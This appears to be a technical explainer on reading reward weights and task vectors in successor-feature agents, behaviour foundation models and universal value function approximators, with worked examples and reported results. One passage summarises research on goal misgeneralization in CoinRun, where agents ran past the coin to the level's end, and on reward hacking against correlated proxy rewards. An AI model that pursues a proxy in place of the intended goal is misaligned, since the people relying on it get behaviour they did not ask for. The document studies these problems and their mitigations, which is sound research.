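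An estimate of the weights is therefore more useful with its uncertainty than as a single point, because the uncertainty shows which weights the rewards have determined and which the method has filled in. The uncertainty also helps when nobody can name the learned features, since an observer can still compute the margin for any transition they recognise.

### Choosing a task vector optimistically

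Rupf and colleagues developed the ellipsoid to help an agent act. The standard way to find the task vector for a behaviour foundation model is to fit it to a large set of states with known rewards, 50,000 in their comparison. Labelling so many states can take a lot of work, for example when a person has to judge success from images. OpTI-BFM starts with no labels and learns the vector while it acts.

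At each step the agent looks for the policy that would bring the highest return under the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid. Write ψ(s, z) for the successor features of the policy that the vector z selects. The rule is to choose the z with the highest value of

ψ(s, z) · ŵ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

The first term is the return that the current estimate predicts, and the square root adds a bonus for uncertainty. The agent takes one action from the chosen policy, observes the reward, updates ŵ and V, and chooses again. If the favourable weights were right, it has collected a high return; otherwise, the new reward is evidence against them and the ellipsoid shrinks. In this rule, z only selects a policy, while w is a hypothesis about the rewards. In a well-trained model, the best policy for given weights is roughly the one that those weights select, so the method draws 128 candidates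 for z from an ellipsoid twice as wide in every direction.

This rule doesn't always resolve an ambiguity. Suppose the agent can now choose between a coin alone, an exit alone and the familiar pair, each one step away. With β = 1 and ten observations, the pair scores 0.95 + 0.31 = 1.26 and the coin 0.48 + 0.72 = 1.20, so the agent stays with the pair. It tries one of the others only after 19 observations, when the bonus for the pair has shrunk enough. With β = 0.1 it never does. Staying with the pair makes sense for an agent that seeks return, since the pair reliably gives a reward of 1, but an observer can't rely on such an agent to find out what a coin is worth.

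Rupf and colleagues prove a bound on the method's regret, which is the total return it loses over n episodes compared with an agent that used the true task vector from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than d√n, where d is the number of features. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof requires four assumptions:

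- The successor features are exact, and each policy is optimal for the vector that selects it.
- The reward is linear in the features, apart from independent noise with mean 0.
- The agent finds the exact maximum of the selection rule.
- The feature vectors and the true weight vector have bounded length.

The bound also applies to a slower version of the method that changes z only between episodes. When the successor features are inexact or the reward isn't quite linear, the bound gains terms that grow at least in proportion to n, so the average loss may never fall to zero.

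Under the same conditions on the reward and on the lengths, there is a formula for β that keeps the true weights inside the ellipsoid at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = √λ · S + σ√(log(det V / λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ))

Here S is the maximum possible length of the true vector and σ is the noise level. For the coin-and-exit task after ten observations, with S = 1, σ = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, β is about 1.3.

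### How well OpTI-BFM works

Rupf and colleagues tested OpTI-BFM on three simulated bodies (a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped) with four tasks each. They used a forward-backward model with 50 features, trained with three random seeds. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM matched the performance of the vector fitted to 50,000 labelled states. LoLA, an earlier method that searches for a good vector without using the linear relation between features and rewards, improved more slowly. OpTI-BFM also improved faster when it changed the vector at every step instead of once per episode, although the regret bound covers only once-per-episode changes.

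A simpler variant draws z from a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance V⁻¹. It did clearly worse on the cheetah but remained competitive elsewhere. In another variant, the agent requests a reward label only when the label would shrink the ellipsoid by more than a set amount. In easier tasks it performed as well with less than a tenth of the labels. In a maze where only the goal cell gave a reward, the agent explored the whole maze before settling in the goal cell.

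The method tolerated some violations of its assumptions. When the researchers added errors to the successor features, performance declined gradually as the errors grew. It approached that of random vectors only at errors of about 1,000, roughly three times the maximum length of the successor features. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to rewards between −1 and 1 slowed learning considerably.

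For rewards that change over time, another variant multiplies the influence of each old observation by a factor ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.999, an observation from 1,000 steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. The researchers tested this on a walker whose target speed began to change after 10,000 steps of a 30,000-step episode. With ρ = 1, which keeps all observations at full strength, the agent adapted poorly. Lower values followed the target more closely, but if ρ was too low, the uncertainty didn't shrink fast enough and the agent could settle on poor behaviour. Weights from this variant describe a recent average of the task, so they can lag behind the current task when it changes quickly.

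These results are encouraging for control, but they give less evidence about how well the weights can be read. The researchers measured return, and an agent can earn a full return with the wrong weights as long as the coin stays at the exit. Instead of using the formula for β, they tried fixed values of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 and kept the one with the highest return in each environment. The ellipsoid's shape still shows which directions the data cover, but nobody knows how likely the ellipsoid is to contain the true weights.

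### CoinRun and correlated proxies

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports a similar ambiguity in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end. These agents had no separate reward weights to inspect. Ridge regression would have split the weight evenly between the coin and the end of the level, but the trained networks favoured the end. The training rewards were consistent with either goal, so this preference came from the learning method.

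*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) shows that goal misgeneralization can persist when training maximises average return, because levels that separate the two goals may be too rare to affect that average much. Minimising the worst-case regret over levels rules it out in theory, but the practical methods didn't always succeed in the experiments.

The rewards may also be only a proxy for what the designer wants. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy and assume that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy in the situations that this policy visits. Because many reward functions satisfy this condition, the researchers train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them, so that it can't score highly on the proxy by doing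 something harmful.

In one version of the method, every candidate reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the candidates form a set of weight vectors, much like the ellipsoid. OpTI-BFM acts on the most favourable vector in its set because later rewards will correct a wrong choice. Liu and colleagues' agent never receives the true reward, so it prepares for the least favourable vector. An observer can also use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy might be neglecting. Liu and colleagues derive these weights after rescaling and mixing the features, so the observer has to convert them back before matching them to named features.

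In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy and three other environments, both versions generally had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that keeps the agent close to the reference policy. The version with known features did worse when the true reward depended on features not on its list, as in the traffic task, where the proxy rewards vehicle speed but the true reward depends on commuting time. The assumed correlation is also a weakness, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

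Even a perfect correlation would not resolve the coin-and-exit case. If the proxy rewards coins and the true reward is for exits, their correlation is exactly 1 under any reference policy that always finds coins and exits together. The guarantee Liu and colleagues prove covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. A coin away from the exit is outside those situations, and the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low.

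### Rewards that no weights can reproduce

In the coin-and-exit task the right weights existed and the agent lacked the data to find them. More data can't help if the reward lies outside the span of the features, meaning that no choice of w reproduces it exactly. Suppose the agent earns 1 only when it gets an apple and water on the same step, and the four combinations of the two features are equally frequent. Least squares then gives a weight of 1/3 to each:

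| Apple | Water | Actual reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

These weights assign an apple alone a reward that it never earns. An agent using them would detour to collect a single apple and, ignoring discounting, would value two apples on separate steps as highly as an apple and water together.

The uncertainty estimate does not reveal the error here. After 100 observations of each combination, with a penalty of 1 and β = 1, the predicted reward for an apple alone is 0.33 ± 0.08, which excludes the correct value of 0. Rupf and colleagues calculate how much larger β has to be when the reward is not quite linear. This increase grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations, and computing it requires a limit on how far the reward departs from linearity. Without such a limit,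 an observer can examine the errors of the fit. In this example, the predicted reward is 1/3 too high for every apple or drink on its own and 1/3 too low for every pair, whereas random noise with mean 0 would average out.

The weights also depend on where the agent has been. If pairs are eight times as common as single apples or single drinks, each weight rises from 1/3 to 8/17, or about 0.47. Two agents can therefore arrive at different weights for the same task if they behave differently. Discarding unrewarded transitions, as Barreto and colleagues did when learning features, can also change the weights. If the reward is inside the span and the data are varied enough, the same weights fit every transition, so neither behavior nor data selection affects them.

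One remedy is to add a feature for "apple and water together". It gets a weight of 1 and the other two get 0, so the vector is accurate again, but the designer has to anticipate the combination.

In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) no longer assume that the reward is linear in the features and let it be any function R of them. This allows the reward to favor a middle value of a feature. If the only feature is temperature, a single weight can make warmer or colder better, but rewarding the agent for staying near 20 degrees takes a nonlinear R.

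Changing the reward function isn't enough, because ordinary successor features don't record which features occur together. Compare a path that leads to both apple and water half the time, and to nothing otherwise, with a path that always leads to exactly one of them, each half the time. For a single step, both have the successor features (0.5, 0.5), yet the expected reward is 0.5 on one path and 0 on the other. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda therefore have the agent predict how often it will meet each complete feature vector. They write this prediction as ξ^π(s, a, φ), the discounted sum over future steps of the probability of meeting φ. For features with a finite number of values, the action value is

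Q^π(s, a) = Σ R(φ) ξ^π(s, a, φ)

where the sum runs over all feature vectors. On the path that leads to both half the time, ξ is 0.5 for the pair and 0.5 for nothing, which gives the correct value of 0.5. On the other path it is 0 for the pair, so the value is 0. The agent can still reuse old policies in a new task by replacing R and leaving ξ as it is. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their learning rule converges under standard conditions, and report better results than with ordinary successor features, even on tasks with linear rewards.

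With an unrestricted R, the observer no longer has a short list of weights. For three yes-or-no features, R has eight values, one for each combination, and each is easy to interpret, such as 1 for apple and water together and 0 for an apple alone. For 20 such features, it has more than a million. The agent also needs more data, because a linear fit can predict the reward for an unseen combination from the weights of its parts, while an unrestricted R must be estimated separately for each combination or rely on some other assumption. When the features are continuous, R may be a neural network, and an observer can only input particular feature values and observe the reward it outputs.

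## When the vector that fits the reward is not the one that selects the best policy

Many agents use their estimated weights both to model the reward and to select a policy. A behaviour foundation model, for example, estimates the vector by reward regression and then uses it as the input that selects a policy. Regression finds the vector that best fits the observed rewards, but a different vector may select the policy that collects the most reward. When the two differ, an observer has to know which one they are looking at.

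### Scoring a policy and selecting one

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, gave each job its own vector. Their network takes a policy encoding z as an input, along with the state and the action, and outputs the successor features of the policy that z stands for. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

where z fixes which policy the agent follows after the action and w fixes what each feature is worth. As a code for policies, Borsa and colleagues use tasks: π_z is the best policy for the reward φ · z. One function ψ(s, a, z), called universal successor features, replaces the separate ψᵢ for each stored policy.

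The junction with the side door shows the difference. The encoding z = (1, 0.5, 0.5) represents a policy that favours thorns, so the agent following it walks past the door, giving ψ(Left, z) = (1, 0, 0.9). The encoding z = (1, 0.5, −0.5) represents a policy under which the agent leaves by the door, giving ψ(Left, z) = (1, 0, 0). If the current task penalises thorns, with w = (1, 0.5, −0.5), Left scores 0.55 under the first policy and 1 under the second. Someone who mistook the encoding (1, 0.5, 0.5) for reward weights would think the agent was seeking thorns, but it is only using an old policy to make a prediction.

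Keeping the vectors apart lets the agent score any policy in the family on any task. For a new task w′, it picks a set C of candidate encodings and applies generalized policy improvement to them, as it would to stored policies. It may seem pointless to try anything except z = w′, but the network's predictions can be poor at a vector on which it never trained. Borsa and colleagues bound the loss by

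2/(1 − γ) · min over z in C of ( φ_max ‖w′ − z‖ + ‖w′‖ ε(z) )

where ε(z) is the largest error in the predicted successor features at z. Suppose the water weight at the junction rises to 0.7, so that w′ has length 1.32, and the agent knows the successor features for the old weights exactly. The old vector contributes its distance of 0.2 to the bound. The new vector contributes 1.32 × ε, which is more than 0.2 once the prediction error exceeds 0.15. In that case the bound is tighter for the "wrong" vector.

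Borsa and colleagues saw something similar in the room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. After training on the four single-object tasks, the agent did better on new tasks with the four training vectors as candidates than with w′ alone. Adding w′ to the four sometimes lowered the return, especially on tasks with negative rewards. They think errors in the predictions at w′ are a likely cause. When they trained on encodings spread more widely around the training tasks, w′ alone did almost as well as the four.

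Old vectors are sometimes the worse choice. In a smaller example, a traveller wants coffee, food or a mixture, and the agent has trained only on the pure coffee and pure food tasks. Neither policy explores the town to find places that serve both, so reusing them is suboptimal for most mixtures. Universal successor features trained on random encodings came close to the best possible return, whether the candidates were w′ or five random encodings.

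*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the separation to the dynamics. Ordinary successor features can't adjust when the dynamics change. The paper's agent scores actions with w and a second vector, p, for the current task's dynamics, and selects policies with z and a matching vector, q. If p and q differ, the prediction is exact only for the first transition. The method reached 93.6% policy accuracy on a grid benchmark where both rewards and dynamics changed, compared with 86.7% for a baseline modelled on Borsa and colleagues' agent.

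### One vector for both jobs

Behaviour foundation models usually set z = w. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, define the policy as

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, z) · z

and find z for a new task by reward regression. The agent then needs no list of candidates and no further training.

This design also simplifies training. The agent only ever scores π_z on the task z, so Touati and colleagues train the product ψ(s, a, z) · z instead of each component of ψ, and report that this improves performance. But many vectors have the same product with z, and the training error doesn't distinguish between them. At the original junction, without the side door, the correct prediction for Left is (1, 0, 0.9). With z = (1, 0.5, −0.5) it gives 0.55, but so does (0.55, 0, 0), which contains about half an apple and no thorn. An observer therefore can't assume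 that the contributions wᵢ × ψᵢ are accurate in such a model, or that ψ(s, a, z) · w′ correctly scores the policy on another task. The forward-backward models in the same paper do train on the full vector, with an extra term for the matching case.

Many designs also normalise the vector by rescaling it to a fixed length. Touati and colleagues use √d, where d is the number of features, and others use 1. This doesn't change the agent's choices, because all the weights are scaled by the same factor. At length 1, the junction's weights become (0.82, 0.41, −0.41), with the same signs and ratios. But an observer can no longer tell from the vector whether an apple brings a reward of 1 or 100, and φ · z no longer estimates the reward of a transition in its original units.

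Normalisation also removes a sign of poor fit. When the features explain almost nothing about a reward, least squares tends to return a short vector, but rescaling makes it the same length as one that fits the reward perfectly.

### Nine common samples and one rare one

A case with a single feature is enough to separate the two jobs. Suppose an agent can go to either of two places and stay there. The common place has feature 1 and pays 0.1 per step, while the rare place has feature −1 and pays 0.5. The data contain nine samples from the common place and one from the rare place. Least squares gives

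z = (9 × 1 × 0.1 + (−1) × 0.5) / 10 = 0.04

This vector predicts a reward of 0.04 in the common place and −0.04 in the rare one, so the best state ranks last. The table compares it with other vectors, using a discount factor of 0.9 for the return.

| z | Predicted reward, common place | Predicted reward, rare place | Total squared error | Agent goes to | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.32 | Common place | 1 |
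| −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.39 | Rare place | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 11.14 | Rare place | 5 |

The vector −1 has about 34 times the squared error of the least-squares solution, 0.04, but its policy collects five times as much reward. Most of that error comes from the vector's length, since −0.04 selects the same policy and fits almost as well as 0.04. A design that rescales vectors to length 1 allows only 1 and −1, so an observer would see the regression's 0.04 as a confident-looking 1. Yet 0.04 fits hardly better than predicting 0 everywhere, which has a squared error of 0.34.

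The observer should read 0.04 as a summary of the samples, since it is the single multiplier that best predicts these ten rewards. It mostly reflects the common place, which supplied nine of them, and isn't evidence that the rare place gives low rewards. The −1 identifies the policy that goes to the rare place. Read as a reward weight, it would mean that each step in the common place gives a reward of −1, when the actual reward is 0.1.

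### Adjusting the fit to protect high rewards

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, a preprint from October 2026, try to correct this kind of error without any further interaction with the environment. Their method, BLS, starts from a bound on the lost value. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the fitted reward φ · z, and π_r and π_r̂ the best policies for each. Then

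value of π_r − value of π_r̂ ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖_∞

with both values measured in the true reward. ‖Δr‖_∞ is the largest error of the fitted reward in any state. ‖ΔM‖₁ measures how differently the two policies behave: it adds up the differences in their expected discounted visits to every state, from whichever starting state makes the total largest.

The bound holds because π_r̂ is the best policy for the fitted reward, so it does at least as well as π_r on that reward. Any loss on the true reward must therefore come from errors in r̂, and an error in a state matters only to the extent that the two policies visit that state differently. The loss is at most the sum, over all states, of the visit difference times the reward error, and the bound replaces every error with the largest one.

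With z = 0.04, the largest reward error in the two-place example is 0.54. The selected policy makes 10 discounted visits to the common place and the best policy makes 10 to the rare place, so the visit difference is 20. The bound on the loss is 0.54 × 20 = 10.8, and the actual loss is 4. With z = −1, the reward error rises to 1.1, but the selected policy is the best policy, so the visit difference and the bound are both 0.

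An agent can't minimise the visit difference directly, because it would have to know the best policy already. Tu and colleagues use a substitute. They put the states with the highest rewards in a set G and the rest in a set N, and minimise

log Σ_G exp(−φ · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ · z) + λ · (mean of (φ · z − φ · z_LS)²)

where z_LS is the least-squares vector. The first term raises the lowest predicted rewards in G and the second lowers the highest ones in N, which makes this a soft-margin loss. The last term is a trust region, which penalises predictions that move away from those of least squares. BLS takes 500 gradient steps and rescales z to length 1 after each.

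Without the rescaling, the minimum in the two-place example is at z = 0.04 − 1/λ, where λ is the weight the designer gives to the original fit. The agent goes to the rare place if λ is below 25 and stays with the common one if λ is above 25. Tu and colleagues found that small values of λ suit sparse rewards, which only a few states give, and large values suit dense rewards, which vary over most states.

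The method assumes that rewards with a similar ranking lead to similar behaviour, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge is an empirical observation and not a guarantee. The assumption fails at the original junction, without the side door. Raising the water weight there from 0.5 to 0.7 still leaves apples first, water second and thorns last, but the agent switches from Left to Right.

### How well the adjustment works

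Tu and colleagues tested BLS on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, using five kinds of learned features. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three random seeds:

| Features | Least squares, average | BLS, average | Largest gain on a task | Largest loss on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 15.1 to 34.7 | 19.9 to 18.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 56.0 to 65.5 | 19.5 to 13.3 |
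| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 2.8 to 25.6 | 84.5 to 82.0 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 77.5 to 88.8 | 51.5 to 45.7 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 to 55.9 | none |

On a task where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, Laplacian features improved from 48.1% to 67.3%. The drop from 51.5% to 45.7% was also on a maze task. With three seeds, a difference of a few points on a single task may be chance, but the gains in the averages are less likely to be. When the agents received camera images instead of joint positions, all five averages rose again, though ICVF's rose only from 23.2% to 23.3%.

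In another test, the researchers trained HILP features of different sizes for one maze and kept the number of reward samples fixed. Success with least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, even though a longer feature vector can represent more rewards. Success with BLS stayed between 79% and 88% at every size.

On dense rewards, BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks, averaged over four kinds of features, and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The researchers treated the top 5% of samples as G and chose λ so that the cosine similarity between the new and original vectors was 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Across five independently trained humanoid models, the average return relative to an expert rose from 0.496 to 0.648. Two vectors that might look nearly the same can thus select policies of quite different quality.

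Weighted regression, a simpler correction, also helped on the humanoid tasks. It counts each sample in proportion to e^(10r), which gives high rewards more influence. In the two-place example, the rare sample would count about 55 times as much as each common one, enough to make z negative. Weighted regression reached 0.613, and BLS raised this to 0.700.

For forward-backward features, Tu and colleagues also compared BLS with ZOL, a method from *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) that corrects for the difference between the states in the data and the states the selected policy would visit. ZOL averaged 40.2% on the nine tasks, about the same as least squares, but on one manipulation task it scored 33.5% compared with 7.6% for least squares. Starting BLS from ZOL's vector raised the average to 44.3%. The same model and reward can therefore produce at least four different vectors, depending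 on the procedure.

### Searching for a better vector by acting

An agent can also try out vectors in the environment and keep what works. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the regression vector, which they call z_r, and search for a better z while the rest of the model stays fixed. They propose two methods:

- **ReLA** trains a small extra network to predict the return from the part of the reward that the fit missed. In the two-place example, the missed reward is 0.06 in the common place and 0.54 in the rare one, which would push the agent towards the rare place. The method then moves z in the direction that raises the corrected value.
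- **LoLA** draws several vectors close to the current one and runs each policy for a fixed number of steps from the same state. It adds an estimate of the return after that point and moves towards the vectors that did better than the others. It needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

Both methods again use two separate vectors. They keep z_r fixed to score the predicted features and adjust z to select a better policy.

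The researchers tested four behaviour foundation models on 64 tasks and report gains of 10–40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA often got worse at first. ReLA also moved much further from z_r than LoLA. After 300 episodes, the two performed about equally well on the smaller simulated bodies despite ending at different vectors. Good performance therefore doesn't determine z, so an observer can't infer a unique set of reward weights from a successful z.

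To find out why z_r had fallen short, Sikchi and colleagues ran a long search for z with three of the models, once with the true reward and once with the fitted reward φ · z_r. On the original data, searching with the fitted reward improved results by about 10–15% for two models. If training had been perfect, z_r would already have selected the best policy for the fitted reward, and this search could not have improved on it. So the learned policies are part of the problem, and reading z_r as "the agent does what is best for φ · z_r" is slightly wrong even if φ · z_r matches the task. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results, so the mismatch between the fitted and true rewards matters too.

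How much interaction helps seems to depend on the task. Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes on each of their nine sparse-reward tasks. Averaged over the five kinds of features, the success rate was 20.8% for ReLA and 27.7% for LoLA, compared with 28.7% for least squares without any interaction and 35.1% for BLS. A likely reason is that an agent that seldom reaches the goal in 20 episodes receives few rewards to learn from.

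### Which vectors the agent trained on

The model has to learn which policy goes with each z, and it learns this only for the vectors used in training. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that the usual practice of drawing these vectors uniformly from all directions wastes much of the training.

Their argument concerns how much the choice of policy affects the return on a given task z. Let ψ^π be the total discounted features that a policy collects from the start, so that its return is ψ^π · z. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ψ^π across policies, the variance of the returns is zᵀΣz. The average of this variance over all unit vectors z is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ divided by d, the number of features. If the eigenvalues add up to 2, for example, the average variance is 0.04 with 50 features and 0.002 with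 1,000. When the variance is this small, training noise can hide the difference in return between good and bad policies. The average variance shrinks as d grows only if the eigenvalue sum grows more slowly than d, which depends on how a design scales its features.

Bendib and colleagues instead take their training vectors from recorded behaviour. They pick random stretches of the trajectories, add up the discounted features along each one and rescale the sum to length 1. Of all vectors of that length, this one gives the stretch the highest reward, but other behaviour may earn more under the same vector. They then fit a statistical model to these vectors and use it to generate the training tasks.

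The new sampling raised performance by 20% on average, doing better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. It also held up much better with 1,000 features, where the models trained on uniform vectors nearly failed on two of the three bodies. Mixing uniform vectors back in generally lowered performance. The tests covered only simulated locomotion, and Bendib and colleagues note that behaviour possible but rare in the data may be underrepresented.

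An observer should therefore check whether a vector resembles those used in training. If it doesn't, the policy it selects may be far from the best one for the reward φ · z, and even a correct reading of that reward is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

### What a tuned vector is evidence of

A vector from reward regression is direct evidence about the reward, with the weaknesses already described. A vector tuned for performance is instead direct evidence about the policy, which an observer can run to record where it goes. It supports only indirect conclusions about the reward, and these depend on how it was tuned. If LoLA produced the vector, its policy probably collects more reward than those of nearby vectors. If BLS produced it, the tuning was meant to place the states in G above the rest, but the loss doesn't account for how much the rewards within G differ.

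For the same reason, an observer can no longer rely on φ · z to give the reward for a transition they recognise. This worked for reward weights even when nobody could name the features. After tuning, φ · z is a score that helps to select a policy. In the two-place example, it would be −1 for a step whose reward is 0.1.

Some useful vectors don't come from fitting rewards. In one test by Tu and colleagues, a humanoid had to reach 50 target poses. With least squares, it succeeded in 14.4% of attempts. Using the model's embedding of the target pose directly as z raised this to 50.0%, and BLS added another 1.6 points.

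It would help if designers stored the regression vector next to the tuned one. If the angle between them is large, an observer would know not to read the tuned vector as a description of the task. A small angle is only limited evidence that this reading is safe, given the effect of an 18-degree angle on the humanoids.

### When one vector does both jobs

Touati and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to Borsa and colleagues, that gives conditions under which the two vectors coincide. Suppose the reward is a linear combination of the features, r = φ · w, and the model has learned its successor features and policies exactly. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, regression on sufficiently varied data returns z = w. Then ψ(s, a, w) · w is the true value of the policy π_w. By definition, π_w takes the action with the highest such value in every state, so policy improvement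 leaves it unchanged and it is the best policy for the task.

The two-place example meets the first condition if the designer adds one feature that always equals 1. Least squares then fits both rewards exactly, with a weight of 0.3 on the constant and −0.2 on the original feature. The predicted rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent goes to the rare place. The nine-to-one sample imbalance no longer matters because there is no error to trade off between the two places.

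An agent can sometimes select the best policy even when the reward is outside the span of its features. Touati and colleagues describe a ring of n states in which the agent can step left or right, with the sine and cosine of its position as the only features. These two features are enough to select the best policy for reaching any state. With 12 states and a reward of 1 at the goal, least squares predicts only 0.17 at the goal and −0.17 on the opposite side of the ring. This is a poor estimate of the reward, but it rises steadily towards the goal from both sides, which is all the agent needs to select the best policy. In a maze with horizontal and vertical position as the features, every fitted reward increases in a single direction, and they found that such features don't work for reaching arbitrary goals.

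When both conditions hold, the weights that describe the reward select the best policy. Many other weights select it too, so a vector that selects the best policy may not describe the reward. At the original junction, every water weight below about 0.61 sends the agent Left, so a vector tuned until the agent behaves perfectly could give water a weight of 0.5, 0.1 or −3.

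## Goal embeddings in universal value function approximators

Some agents have a vector for the current goal but no reward weights. They learn a single value function that takes the goal as an input, and a network inside it turns the goal into a vector called the goal embedding. The agent computes a value by taking the dot product of this embedding and a second vector, much as a successor-feature agent does with w and ψ. Despite this similarity, the goal embedding in most designs is not a set of reward weights.

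### One value function for many goals

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, usually shortened to UVFA. A UVFA estimates V(s, g), the best return the agent can get from state s if its goal is g. Each goal has its own reward function, so a UVFA covers many reward functions, while an ordinary value function covers one. In most of the paper's experiments, the goals are states, and entering the goal state gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state three steps from the goal has a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

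The simplest UVFA feeds the state and the goal into one network together. The two-stream form uses two networks, one that maps the state to a vector u(s) and one that maps the goal to a vector v(g) of the same length. A simple function then combines them, usually the inner product:

V(s, g) = u(s) · v(g)

For action values, the first vector also depends on the action, which gives Q(s, a, g) = u(s, a) · v(g), where v(g) is the goal embedding. Ideally, similar goals get similar embeddings, so the agent can estimate values for goals it has never pursued. Borsa and colleagues later combined this idea with successor features to create universal successor features.

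### Factorising a table of values

Schaul and colleagues train the two-stream form in two stages. They first fill a table with known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They factorise the table by finding a short vector for each row and each column, so that the inner products of the row and column vectors approximate the values in the table. The length of these vectors is the rank of the factorisation. They then train one network to produce the row vectors from the states and another to produce the column vectors from the goals. The networks can also handle states and goals that were not in the table.

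The original junction, without the side door, gives a table small enough to factorise by hand. Suppose the goals are to reach the apple, the water or the thorn, and let the rows be the two actions:

| | Apple | Water | Thorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Two numbers per vector are enough to reproduce this table exactly. One solution has u(Left) = (1, 0) and u(Right) = (0, 1), with the goal embeddings v(apple) = (1, 0), v(water) = (0, 0.9) and v(thorn) = (0.9, 0). With only one number per vector (rank 1), the best approximation keeps the row for Left and replaces the row for Right with zeros. The agent would still choose correctly for the apple and the thorn, but both actions would have a value of 0 for the water.

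A low-rank factorisation represents a larger table with far fewer numbers. With 100 states and 100 goals, the table has 10,000 entries, while a factorisation of rank 7 needs only 1,400. Factorising also speeds up training. On a small two-room grid, Schaul and colleagues trained the two-stream form about ten times faster in two stages than by training both networks together from the start.

Where the true values weren't available to fill the table, the researchers first trained a separate value function for each of a limited set of goals. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, they filled the table from 29 of these functions. The resulting UVFA produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the ones learned directly for them. Later designs often skip the table. *Unicorn* (2018) trains a UVFA in one stage from the agent's experience on many tasks.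 *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* calls another method, hindsight experience replay, a popular way to learn UVFAs efficiently. When the agent misses its goal, this method relabels the attempt as if the goal had been a state the agent did reach.

### What the embeddings showed

Schaul and colleagues examined the embeddings in two small environments. One was Lava World, a grid with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. For a one-room version, they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, using a method that places similar vectors close together. The room's free squares form a loop with a dead end, and both the state embeddings and the goal embeddings reproduced this shape. The factorisation recovered it from the values alone, because goals in neighbouring squares have similar values from most starting points.

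"Universal Value Function Approximators" factorised the values for a maze of four rooms at rank 3 and drew each factor over the map. The first factor appeared to separate the interior of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together appeared to encode which room a square was in. These descriptions concern position, and none of the factors resembles a reward for a single event.

"Universal Value Function Approximators" also tests how accurate the estimated values must be for an agent to act well. Policy quality is the return of a policy that favours actions with high estimated values, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. As the rank of the embeddings increased, policy quality soon levelled off, while the error in the values kept falling. A rank of 7 was enough for a policy quality of about 0.9. An agent can therefore act well with embeddings that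 give inaccurate values, just as a successor-feature agent can act well with weights that fit the reward poorly.

The agents could also pursue new goals, with mixed success. In Lava World, where each goal was an image of the desired state, the researchers trained the UVFA on half of the possible states as goals, and it reached useful policy quality on the other half. A harder test used the four-room maze, with training goals in only three of the rooms. For goals in the fourth room, policy quality was 24%, plus or minus 8 points, which is clearly better than random behaviour but far from optimal. Training had included starting states in the fourth room, and the state and goal networks shared some layers, so knowledge about states could carry over to goals.

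*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) extended the factorisation to agents that first choose a skill and then the actions within it. The table gains a dimension for the skills, and every skill gets its own embedding. After training on 25 goals in three rooms, the agent reached goals in the fourth room in close to the fewest possible steps. Plain UVFAs did worse, though the test covered only three unseen goals. Arora found that a rank of 50 was enough to reproduce the values accurately, but this figure isn't comparable with the rank of 7 that gave good policies, because the two were judged by different standards.

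### Why a goal embedding is not a set of reward weights

In Q = ψ · w, changing w alone gives the value of the same behaviour in a new task. The product u(s) · v(g) is instead the value of the best behaviour for g, so changing g also changes the behaviour being evaluated. The goal embedding v(g) has to account for this change because u(s) doesn't depend on the goal.

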